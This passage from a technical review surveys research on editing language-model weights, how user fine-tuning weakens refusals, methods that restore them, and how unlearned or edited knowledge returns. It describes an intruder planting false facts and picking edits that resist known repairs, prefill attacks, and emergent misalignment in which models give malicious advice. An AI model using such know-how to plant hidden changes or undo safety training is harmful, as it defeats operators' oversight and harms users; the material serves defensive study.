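Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. The algebra of ROME makes this plausible. ROME changes one matrix from W to W + D, where D has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a single direction that depends on the key. It leaves all other layers unchanged. The edit replaces the output for the subject's key, but it can't delete the same fact from another layer or prevent a slightly different key from retrieving the old value.

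The mask's success on unseen facts is good evidence for this view. A mask trained on other people's mother tongues contains nothing about Danielle Darrieux and can only delete weights, so if the model returns to "French" for her, that answer must come from the remaining weights. Some of these recoveries could still be good guesses, since a model might infer the language from a French name.

Holmov and colleagues also traced which parts of the model contribute to the new answer. After an edit, the attention steps in later layers contribute much more to the new answer than they normally would to the old one, while the later MLPs behave much as before. Applying the mask removes this increase. The researchers call the increase overattention and regard it as the mechanism by which an edit overrides the old answer.

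They then applied the mask to a clean model before editing it, and ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They interpret this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But some edits still succeed, so ROME can sometimes work around the missing weights. A random mask of the same size would be a useful control, because losing any tenth of a matrix might make it harder to edit.

Baser and colleagues recovered the original answers without changing any weights. They trained 16 vectors on 1,000 edited facts, then tested them on another 1,000, placing the same vectors before every prompt. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for the shared mask. An ordinary-text version, which a user could type, recovered 49 per cent.

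The vectors appear to work partly by changing the key. They reduced the output that a MEMIT edit adds at the edited layers by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama-3-8B. This fits the algebra, since an edit has less effect on an input that no longer lies along its direction. But the edit's output shrank about as much for facts that the method failed to recover, so the change of key can't be the whole explanation.

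The same vectors also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent on average, so some of the recovered facts may reflect better recall in general. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the old fact remains intact in any particular place inside the model.

These results matter most when someone edits a model to protect privacy. If an operator edits a model to stop it from giving out a person's phone number, ordinary questions may no longer produce the number while other prompts still do, so the edit works more like an output filter than like erasure. The same weakness helps with repairs, because the truth is usually still recoverable after someone edits in a falsehood.

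### Edits that are harder to undo

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short facts with a single planted answer, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. A change to a model's tone or to a user's preferences has no original one-word answer to look for. The researchers also used published editing methods with standard settings, and the intruder did not try to hide.

An intruder who knew about these repairs could choose an editing method that resists them. AlphaEdit was designed to protect other facts, but EditScope almost completely fails against it, and the component-dropping repair has to delete much of each matrix. The intruder could probably do better still by testing edits against known repairs before releasing the model. They could also use ordinary fine-tuning on false statements, which need not leave the compact trace that these repairs rely on.

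Some evidence suggests that a repair can work on an editing method it wasn't trained on. Baser and colleagues trained their vectors on one method and tested them on others, and the vectors still recovered 74 to 83 per cent of answers. But all five methods compute their keys and values in the same way as MEMIT and differ only in how they write the change into the weights, so the test doesn't show how well the vectors would work on a method built on different principles.

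### What stored weights reveal

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that a model's base weights can be recovered from several LoRA-adapted copies, even when the owner has merged the adapters and published only the results. They recovered the weights of Mistral-7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion with very small errors. Developers had assumed that this was impossible, and some rely on that assumption when they publish a model only after safety training. A company that releases many merged variants of a private base model should assume that outsiders may be able to reconstruct the base.

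A stored edit can likewise reveal its subject. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used patterns in the weight change to identify more than 99 per cent of the subjects of CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B. Their main attack requires the weights from before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing method, and a list of candidates that includes the right names. These conditions are demanding, but a developer who publishes a model and later an edited version gives everyone both sets of weights.

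An operator who edits a model to hide one person's details after a privacy request may draw attention to that person, because comparing the original and edited versions can reveal whom the edit concerns. Sun, Luo and colleagues propose a defence that mixes decoy subjects into the edit, and report that it reduces the leak with little loss of editing quality. An operator can also avoid publishing both versions.

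### Keeping a record of updates

On CounterFact, dropping the top components brought back 94.5 per cent of the original answers after single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, but 80 per cent or less in the three newer models. Restoring a saved copy of the original weights avoids these losses, so operators should save one before the first edit. They should also record the editing method and its settings, the matrices it changed, and the order of the edits. A checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, lets them check later for unauthorized changes to the model.

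Given the findings on leaks, each weight change D is as sensitive as the fact it encodes. If the record also includes D, then D needs the same encryption and access limits as the user's data and should not be stored in a public repository beside the model. The same applies to the plain-text list of edits, since anyone who obtains it can read their content directly.

After rebuilding the model without a user's edit, the operator must also delete that user's entry, the saved change and any old copies of the edited model. If the operator must keep proof of the deletion, a date and a case number are enough.

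## Safety training weakened by user fine-tuning, and how it is restored

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and this training is itself a change to the weights. When an operator later fine-tunes the model on a user's data, its refusal rate (the share of harmful requests it declines) may fall, even if the data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration of this. Later experiments found drops of different sizes, but several repairs can reverse most of the drop while keeping most of what the model learned from the user.

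### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Refusals seem to depend on a small part of what the weights encode. Researchers find a refusal direction the same way they find a steering vector, using harmful requests as the positive prompts and harmless ones as the negative prompts. The further an activation lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

Suppose a model refuses when an activation's position along the direction is above 8. A harmful request puts the position at 10, and a harmless one puts it at 1. If fine-tuning reduces both positions by a quarter, the harmful request drops to 7.5 and the model answers it. The harmless request drops to 0.75 and the model answers it as before, so ordinary use wouldn't reveal the change.

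In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with a copy that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data. In the medical model, the layer they examined added roughly a quarter less along the refusal direction on harmful prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts were also harder to tell apart by their activations.

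Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect this signal. The loss depends only on the tokens in the user's records, and every request in a history of film tags or emails gets an answer. A training step that makes those answers more probable can weaken refusals as a side effect, and no example in the data counteracts this.

### How far refusals fall

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers written by people. They trained rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices for one pass over the data. The share of harmful answers to 382 harmful prompts rose from 1.4 to 25.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 to 24.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0 to 21.4 per cent on Llama-2-7B.

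In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama-3.1-8B to label film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 harmless examples. The share of harmful answers barely changed, rising from 1.5 to 1.6 per cent.

Both teams used a version of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, so the judge probably doesn't explain the gap. They took their harmful prompts from different collections, and Bach and colleagues' learning rate was 20 times as high. The training data may matter too. A Dolly example pairs a request with a full, helpful answer, and the model has to break that pattern to refuse. A one-word label for a film review is much less like an answer to a harmful request. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on other kinds of harmless data, medical questions and general instructions, also weakened refusals.

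### Measuring safety against capability

A change in the refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the fine-tuning worked. The measured fall can be large or small depending on the learning rate and stopping point. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should first choose the settings that give the best results on the intended task, as a practitioner would, and then measure safety at those settings.

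They fine-tuned four chat models on harmless data. Four of their five datasets have answers that a program can check: school maths problems, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each model and dataset, they tried ranks 16 and 64, adapted either the query and value matrices or all the main matrices, and saved the model after each of five training passes. They tested the saved models on 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks.

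The next table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, before fine-tuning and for the most accurate fine-tuned version on each task.

| Model | Before | Maths | Science reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
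| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The harmful share fell in five of the 16 cases. Most of the increases were small, and the two largest are probably measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models had lost the ability to write a normal answer and often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

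Counting refusals can lead to a different conclusion about safety than measuring harmful answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge that records only whether the model complied with a request. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with a warning or general information and reveal nothing harmful. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes, harmful answers became rarer while compliance rose overall, so refusal counts alone would suggest that the model had become less safe.

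The choice of prompts can also reverse the result. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one collection of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

Safety was usually worst after the first or second pass through the training data and then improved, while accuracy was highest at the end. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. This is a concern for private adapters, because Chen and colleagues got their best results for individual users after only one or two passes. An operator who stops there to avoid overfitting may stop when refusals are weakest.

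Tying safety to capability works best when a program can check the answers. A user's writing style has no correct answer, but an operator can still choose settings by results on held-out records first and then test refusals. It also helps to measure the perplexity of the answers to harmful prompts, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, because a high value may mean that the safety judge is scoring nonsense.

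### Adapters trained for one person

All these experiments trained on data from many people. There seem to be no published tests of refusals in text-writing adapters trained on one person's history, such as those made with OPPU, so the risk for a private adapter can only be inferred. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate one-twentieth of Bach and colleagues', and most users have far fewer than 15,000 records, which suggests a smaller effect. On the other hand, an adapter trained on someone's conversations with an assistant would be trained on thousands of requests that the assistant answered, much as in Dolly.

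The nearest evidence concerns reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), researchers started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned it on individual people's preferences. On two of three datasets, it became better at predicting the person's preferences but substantially worse at both safety and reasoning. All the scores stayed about the same on the third, where people's preferences left little room for personalization.

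Keeping a user's history as text can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that, in most categories, assistants complied with more harmful requests when they had a memory of the user, even though the memories were harmless. Safety declined more in systems that stored detailed episodes than in one that stored abstract summaries. The operator can restore the earlier behaviour by leaving the memories out of the prompt.

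### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals affect only harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. A model trained to give dangerous medical advice, for example, may also give malicious answers to questions about work or money. Harmless data poses a different risk, but training a private adapter could cause emergent misalignment if the user's own history were full of reckless or deceptive advice.

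A very small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-1 adapter, a set-up that earlier researchers had used to produce this effect. The update can be strong despite its low rank because the scaling constant was 256. For comparison, the experiments also used more flexible rank-32 adapters on all the main matrices, with a scaling constant of 64.

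Further training can restore a misaligned model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) merged the misaligned adapter into the base model, attached a fresh rank-32 adapter, and trained it on 4,100 examples of good behaviour. With 16 examples per step, one pass takes about 256 steps. The paper counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge gave it a low score for alignment and a reasonable score for coherence, to avoid mistaking nonsense for misalignment.

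At most, this kind of correction restores the model's behaviour. The merged model still contains the harmful update, plus a second update that counteracts it, so removing the second one should bring the bad behaviour back. It is still unclear how reliable retraining is. *An Emergent Mirage* tests whether the misalignment and its reversal are both robust, and varies the order of training to see whether a model's final behaviour depends on that order as well as on the data.

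### Projecting the update with Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA, a 2024 method by Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues, corrects an adapter after training without using any data. The operator needs two versions of the shared model, one from before its safety and instruction training and one from after. For each adapted matrix, the difference

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

shows how that training changed the weights. Safe LoRA projects the user's update D onto the directions in V. If the projected update is very different from D, the method uses it in place of D, and otherwise leaves D alone.

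Suppose, in two dimensions, that alignment moved the weights along (1, 0) and the user's update is (0.3, 0.9). The projection of the update onto the alignment direction is (0.3, 0). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.32, so with a threshold of 0.5 the method would keep only the projection. This removes most of the movement unrelated to alignment, which may include some of what the user wanted. The projection also ignores sign. An update of (−0.3, 0) moves the weights directly against the alignment direction, but the projection would leave it unchanged.

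Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on the four tasks with checkable answers, comparing the most accurate ordinary LoRA model with the most accurate Safe LoRA model in each of the 16 combinations. Safe LoRA gave fewer harmful answers in 11 of the 16 and lower task accuracy in 11 of the 16. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths, it cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 68.5 to 67.8 per cent. But for the same model on science reasoning, harmful answers rose from 3.6 to 6.7 per cent and accuracy fell from 74.1 to 69.9 per cent. For Qwen3-8B on maths, both safety and accuracy improved.

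This comparison used only the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, so it does not measure how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. XSTest also has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, and running them would show whether the lower harmfulness comes with more needless refusals.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that protects safety during training. The method computes a fixed module from safety data and trains the adapter with that module in place. The module keeps the adapter's changes at right angles to the features the model uses for safety.

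### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach and colleagues start from the idea that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's treatment of harmful text intact. They measured the losses of six models on 330 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. The before and after losses correlated at 0.77 to 0.995, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

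The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a high correlation means only that the model still ranks the texts in much the same order. A model can do that while answering requests it used to refuse. For example, if three harmful texts have losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 7, 8 and 9 afterwards, the correlation is 1 even though all three texts have become more probable. The success of the repair is better evidence for the claim.

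The repair looks for a change to the adapter that makes harmful text less probable and has little effect on the user's task. It aims to

maximise L_harmful, subject to L_user ≤ L_user(before the repair) + 0.1,

where L is the usual loss. Simply following the gradient of L_harmful could damage the user's task, so Bach and colleagues use

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harmful.

The matrix H describes the curvature of the user's loss, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying the step by the inverse of H shrinks it in directions where the user's task is sensitive and preserves it in the others.

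For example, an adapter might have two parameters. If the user's loss has a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 1), the formula gives a step of (0.01, 1), almost entirely in the second parameter. This step raises the harmful loss by about 1.01 and the user's loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the harmful loss would raise the user's loss by about 12.9.

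A real adapter has millions of parameters, so the program approximates H⁻¹ using gradients from both the user's data and harmful prompts. It computes the gradient from another 50 harmful prompts and repeats the procedure three times.

The next table shows results after fine-tuning on Dolly. Bach and colleagues did not include Safe LoRA in their tests on Qwen.

| Version | Harmful answers, per cent: Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Task loss: Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
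|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| LoRA, no repair | 25.5 | 24.7 | 21.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | – | 0.0 | 1.3 | – | 1.2 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Curvature-aware | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Curvature-aware restoration reversed at least 93 per cent of the increase in harmful answers on every model. It kept roughly 86 to 92 per cent of the improvement in task loss, though this estimate is crude because the figures are rounded. SaLoRA kept more of the benefit of the user's fine-tuning and was equally safe on Llama-2-7B, so the better choice depends on the model. The restored Llama-3.1-8B also solved 76.5 per cent of school maths problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the unrepaired version and 75.2 per cent for the original.

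The repair only partly restored Llama-3.1-8B's resistance to an attack that exploits the model's reliance on the first words of its answer. Under this attack, the model gave harmful completions in 63.0 per cent of cases after the repair, compared with 78.4 per cent without the repair and 47.4 per cent for the original model.

Bach and colleagues did not count how many harmless requests the restored models refused. This gap matters because the method only makes harmful text less probable and does not teach the model what to say instead. The method is also slow for a service with many users. Its three rounds take about 21 to 23 minutes on a powerful graphics card, longer than Tan and colleagues needed to train a whole private adapter.

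### Retraining two chosen layers

SLDR, a method from Zhang and colleagues, briefly trains the model for safety and uses the result only for requests that look harmful. They designed it for fine-tuning services whose customers may slip harmful examples into their data, but it also works after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The program first finds the layers with the strongest effect on refusals. It multiplies the weights in one layer by 1 + α, then by 1 − α, with α set to 0.1 or 0.2. Each time, it counts refusals on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". A layer's score is

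κ = (refusals with stronger weights − refusals with weaker weights) / α,

and the program keeps the larger of the two values. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200 and its neighbour, layer 12, scored −185, while many layers scored close to zero. SLDR picks the layers with the highest and lowest scores. It then trains a separate recovery adapter on those two layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

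When a request arrives, the service compares the request's activation at the highest-scoring layer with stored activations for harmful and harmless examples. If the activation is closer on average to those of the harmful examples, the service switches on the recovery adapter. Otherwise, the user's fine-tuned model answers as usual. This check adds about 0.017 seconds to a response that takes 0.31 seconds.

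After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on film reviews, a harmless task, SLDR cut its harmful answers from 1.6 to 0.1 per cent and lowered task accuracy only from 92.4 to 92.1 per cent. The rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning was 1.5 per cent, so SLDR made the model stricter than the original. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, SLDR cut the rate from 11.4 per cent to zero with no loss of accuracy. It was much less effective against prompts written to get around refusals. On one set of these, harmful answers fell from 18.2 to 15.5 per cent, still above the original model's 12.9.

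Choosing exactly those two layers may not matter much. On Mistral-7B, harmful answers fell from 49.4 per cent to 0.1 per cent with the two chosen layers and to 0.2 per cent with other layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from 3.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent with the chosen layers and to 0.9 per cent with others. A hundred examples of safe answers therefore restored most refusals even when used to train other layers.

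Routing matters more for the user. Accuracy at sorting news articles was 84.3 per cent with routing, but 72.7 per cent when Zhang and colleagues left the recovery adapter on for every request. The system refused none of the harmless news items at the default threshold, but refused 14.5 per cent when the threshold was low enough to send every item through the recovery adapter. The low rate of wrong refusals therefore depends on the router. News items are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so a question about killing a computer process would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might write a harmful request that the router misclassifies as harmless.

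### Restoring the refusal direction

Chhabra and colleagues repair the weights directly, with no training. Their method, SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment), takes the refusal direction r₁ from the original model and uses it to change the attention and MLP output matrices in a layer of the fine-tuned model:

W' = W + αr₁r₁ᵀΠW.

To build Π, the program runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and finds the few directions in which the matrix's outputs are largest. Π keeps the part of an output that lies along those directions and discards the rest. For an input x that used to give the output h = Wx, the new output is

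h' = h + βr₁, with β = αr₁ᵀΠh.

The size of the change, β, depends on how much of the refusal signal is already there. For example, if r₁ has length one and α is 0.5, a harmful request with r₁ᵀΠh = 4 gets 2 added along the refusal direction, while a harmless request with r₁ᵀΠh = 0.4 gets only 0.2. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount to both, which is why it tends to make a model refuse too much.

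The next table shows results for five publicly available fine-tuned models. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of 1,000 harmless instructions that the model refused.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | Requests in the model's own field | Automated attack | Harmless requests refused |
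|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 | +1.3 |

The Llama-2 models had not lost any refusals on plain requests, so the repair had a visible effect only on specialist questions and under attack. The finance version of Gemma-2 is the clearest case of lost refusals, and SPECTRA restored nearly all of them. The number of finance questions that succeeded fell from 102 to 10 out of 142. The table compares each repaired model only with its unrepaired version, so it does not show how close the repaired models came to the originals.

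The models also kept their specialist knowledge. Medical test scores did not change, and law and finance scores changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points. General ability fell by at most 5 points, on yes-or-no questions for the finance version of Gemma-2. That version's ability to keep following an instruction through a long conversation fell from 29 to 13 per cent, but the medical version's rose from 10 to 24 per cent, so this test may be too noisy to support firm conclusions.

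Of these four repairs, only SPECTRA was tested broadly for wrong refusals. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, it raised them by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 20.1 for Steer2Edit, which Sun and colleagues built to convert steering vectors into edits. Simple steering raised them by 94 points, so the model refused nearly everything. SPECTRA might do less well on harmless requests with alarming wording. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned α and the size of Π for each model, which would be laborious for thousands of private adapters.

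### The same structure in damage and repair

Fine-tuning weakens the signal along the refusal direction, and strengthening that signal brings refusals back. The original model's refusal direction works better for this than one computed from the fine-tuned model. In a simpler version of the repair on the medical Llama-2, without Π, the original direction cut the automated attack's success rate from 31 to 4 per cent, while the fine-tuned model's direction cut it only to 25 per cent. The later layers evidently still respond to the old signal. This resembles the finding that ROME edits usually override an old fact without erasing it.

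The repair restores the behaviour without reversing the original damage. Chhabra and colleagues traced almost none of the lost signal to weight changes in the layer they repaired. Most of the loss came from earlier layers, which passed on weaker inputs. SPECTRA leaves those layers unchanged and compensates later in the network. SLDR also recovers the behaviour by adding new weights, and its success with different layers suggests the signal can be restored in many ways.

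An operator who keeps private adapters separate can more simply detach the adapter, which restores the refusal training exactly because it is still in the base weights. A router like the one in SLDR could send suspicious requests to the model without the user's adapter. A harmless request sent there by mistake would get an unpersonalized answer, which is much better than a refusal.

Detaching a private adapter restores refusals only if the shared model still refuses properly. If OPPU's shared task adapter weakens refusals, it weakens them for every user. The operator should test refusals after training the task adapter, and again with a sample of private adapters attached.

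## Safety changes that later training undoes

Developers also change a model's weights to stop it from producing unsafe images, to correct factual errors or to remove dangerous knowledge. They intend these changes to last, but users can weaken them by accident when they fine-tune the model, much as they can weaken refusals. Someone who wants to reverse such a change often needs only a short training run.

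### Edited image models

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested how long edits last in image generators. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce safe pictures for prompts about violence, nudity and similar subjects. They then fine-tuned the edited model on 1,220 unrelated pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. Human judges rated the images for 50 risky prompts. The software has a separate filter that replaces images it classes as explicit with a black image.

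| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

After LoRA training, the model lost five of the eight safe images it had gained from the edit, and it produced slightly more unsafe images than the original model. The results for DoRA and full fine-tuning are harder to interpret. The filter no longer blocked any images, so both safe and unsafe ones became more common. Drawings may trigger the filter less often than realistic pictures do. If black images are counted as unsafe, only LoRA undid much of the edit. The edit cut this combined total from 18 to 9, LoRA raised it to 15, and the other two methods left it at 5 and 8.

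A test on another image model, FLUX, also included a fine-tuned model without the edit, for a clearer comparison. The edit cut unsafe images from 11 to 3. After fine-tuning, the edited model produced 7 and the unedited one 9, so the difference shrank from eight images to two.

An edit against job stereotypes lasted better. It was meant to make prompts such as "CEO" produce men and women equally often, a gender ratio of 0.5. Averaged over six jobs, the ratio was 0.77 in the original Stable Diffusion model and 0.55 after the edit. After four kinds of fine-tuning it was between 0.49 and 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for models fine-tuned without the edit. These averages suggest that much of this edit survived, although He and colleagues conclude that edits generally fail to persist. The ratios for some jobs still shifted a lot. For teachers, fine-tuning with LoRA moved the ratio from 0.53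 to 0.24.

### Corrected facts in language models

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) wrote between 100 and 10,000 facts into language models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as commonsense reasoning questions. The next table shows what percentage of 100 edits from the ZsRE collection worked before and after that fine-tuning.

| Editing method and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
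|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-2-7B | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

LoRA lowered the edits' success rate by 10 to 35 percentage points, and AlphaEdit's edits lost more than MEMIT's on every model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's null-space constraint caused this difference. AlphaEdit writes its changes where they hardly affect the model's other answers, so later training can overwrite them without raising the training loss. Full fine-tuning was much less consistent, leaving almost every edit in GPT-J intact but removing most of those in Llama-2.

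Larger sets of edits were usually more fragile. LoRA fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J from 96.6 to 66.5 per cent. The success rate can also stay fairly stable while many individual edits change. In a similar test on CounterFact, 22 per cent of the edits that had worked stopped working, but the rate fell by only 4.8 points because other edits that had failed at first began to work.

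When fine-tuning removes an edit, the original answer doesn't always return. One edit changed a model's answer about where Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to repair a model that contains a planted falsehood.

Edited facts are also usually lost more easily in later fine-tuning than facts from pretraining, though the editing method matters. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared 50 edited facts in GPT-2 XL with 100 that the model already knew. After editing, the model still gave about 80 per cent of the known facts, and later fine-tuning hardly changed that. Facts edited with MALMEN, which uses a hypernetwork to compute its edits, were retained about as well as pretrained facts in three of four kinds of fine-tuning, while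 ROME and MEMIT did worst. In the fourth, where the training data consisted of other facts phrased like the edits, ROME did best.

The two teams disagree about whether an operator can protect edits by not training the edited layers. Wen and Zhang trained five neighbouring layers at a time and found that this damaged edits most when those layers surrounded the edited one. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as known ones. But when Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers and fine-tuned the rest of Llama-2 after 100 AlphaEdit edits, the success rate fell from 96 to 72 per cent. It fell to 66 per cent when they trained only the edited layers, but rose to 98 per cent when they trained every layer in the model.

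That last figure is surprising, because fine-tuning left only 48 to 66 per cent of the same kind of edits intact in their main experiments. The ranking may therefore depend on the training settings. The methods also differ, since ROME changes one layer and AlphaEdit changes several. Both teams found the most damage when training concentrated on the edited layers, so an operator who wants to keep a correction should at least avoid concentrating training there. It is safest to retest every correction after fine-tuning and reapply any that fail.

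### How much unlearned knowledge returns

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common unlearning method, pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction and is meant to leave its other activations unchanged. Researchers often test the result with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous weapons.

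Knowledge that a model was trained to forget can return quickly. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most unlearning methods brought accuracy on the unwanted subject below 40 per cent, close to the 35 per cent expected from guessing. One pass of training on similar but different data raised accuracy above 45 per cent, and five passes raised it to about 50 per cent. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40 per cent, but the method's developers ran that test themselves.

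Training on even unrelated data can restore some of the knowledge that unlearning removed. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found some recovery with every harmless dataset it tried, and more when the data overlapped with the removed subject. The size of the effect varies widely between unlearning methods. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models still scored well below the original model on WMDP questions after training on Wikipedia text.

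*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the form of the later training text matters more than its subject. In its experiments, sentences about other people restored the forgotten answers if they had the same form as the test questions, while text about the same people or things in a different format did not. If this holds generally, a user could revive unlearned facts by training an adapter on a history of short questions and answers on any subject.

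Researchers have not settled on an explanation for why harmless data has this effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning makes a model less likely to express the knowledge but leaves the relative probabilities of the suppressed answers unchanged. Further training can then make the model more likely to express the knowledge again. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, which excludes most of what a model knows.

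### Telling suppression from removal

A model that recovers a fact after more training may have kept it, or may have learned it from the new data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the test itself can teach the model the fact. It also found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when the new data has the same format as the data used for unlearning, so the choice of format can affect how easily the unlearning seems to be undone.

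A good control is a model that never saw the unwanted data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of linked facts rather than text, gives the control and the unlearned model the same further training and compares them. Suppose both start at 35 per cent on the forgotten facts. If further training takes the unlearned model to 50 per cent and the control to 48, nearly all the gain is new learning. If the control reaches only 36, the unlearned model almost certainly still held the knowledge.

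Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

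A model can behave like a clean model and still contain the knowledge it was meant to lose. This limits any behavioural check of an undone update, even when the KL divergence between the two models is close to zero. For large models, a clean model is rarely available for comparison, because making one means repeating the pretraining.

### Training against later tampering

Some developers try to make safeguards last by simulating attacks during training. TAR, the best-known such method, trains a model to stay safe after simulated fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's activations and trains it to behave safely anyway.

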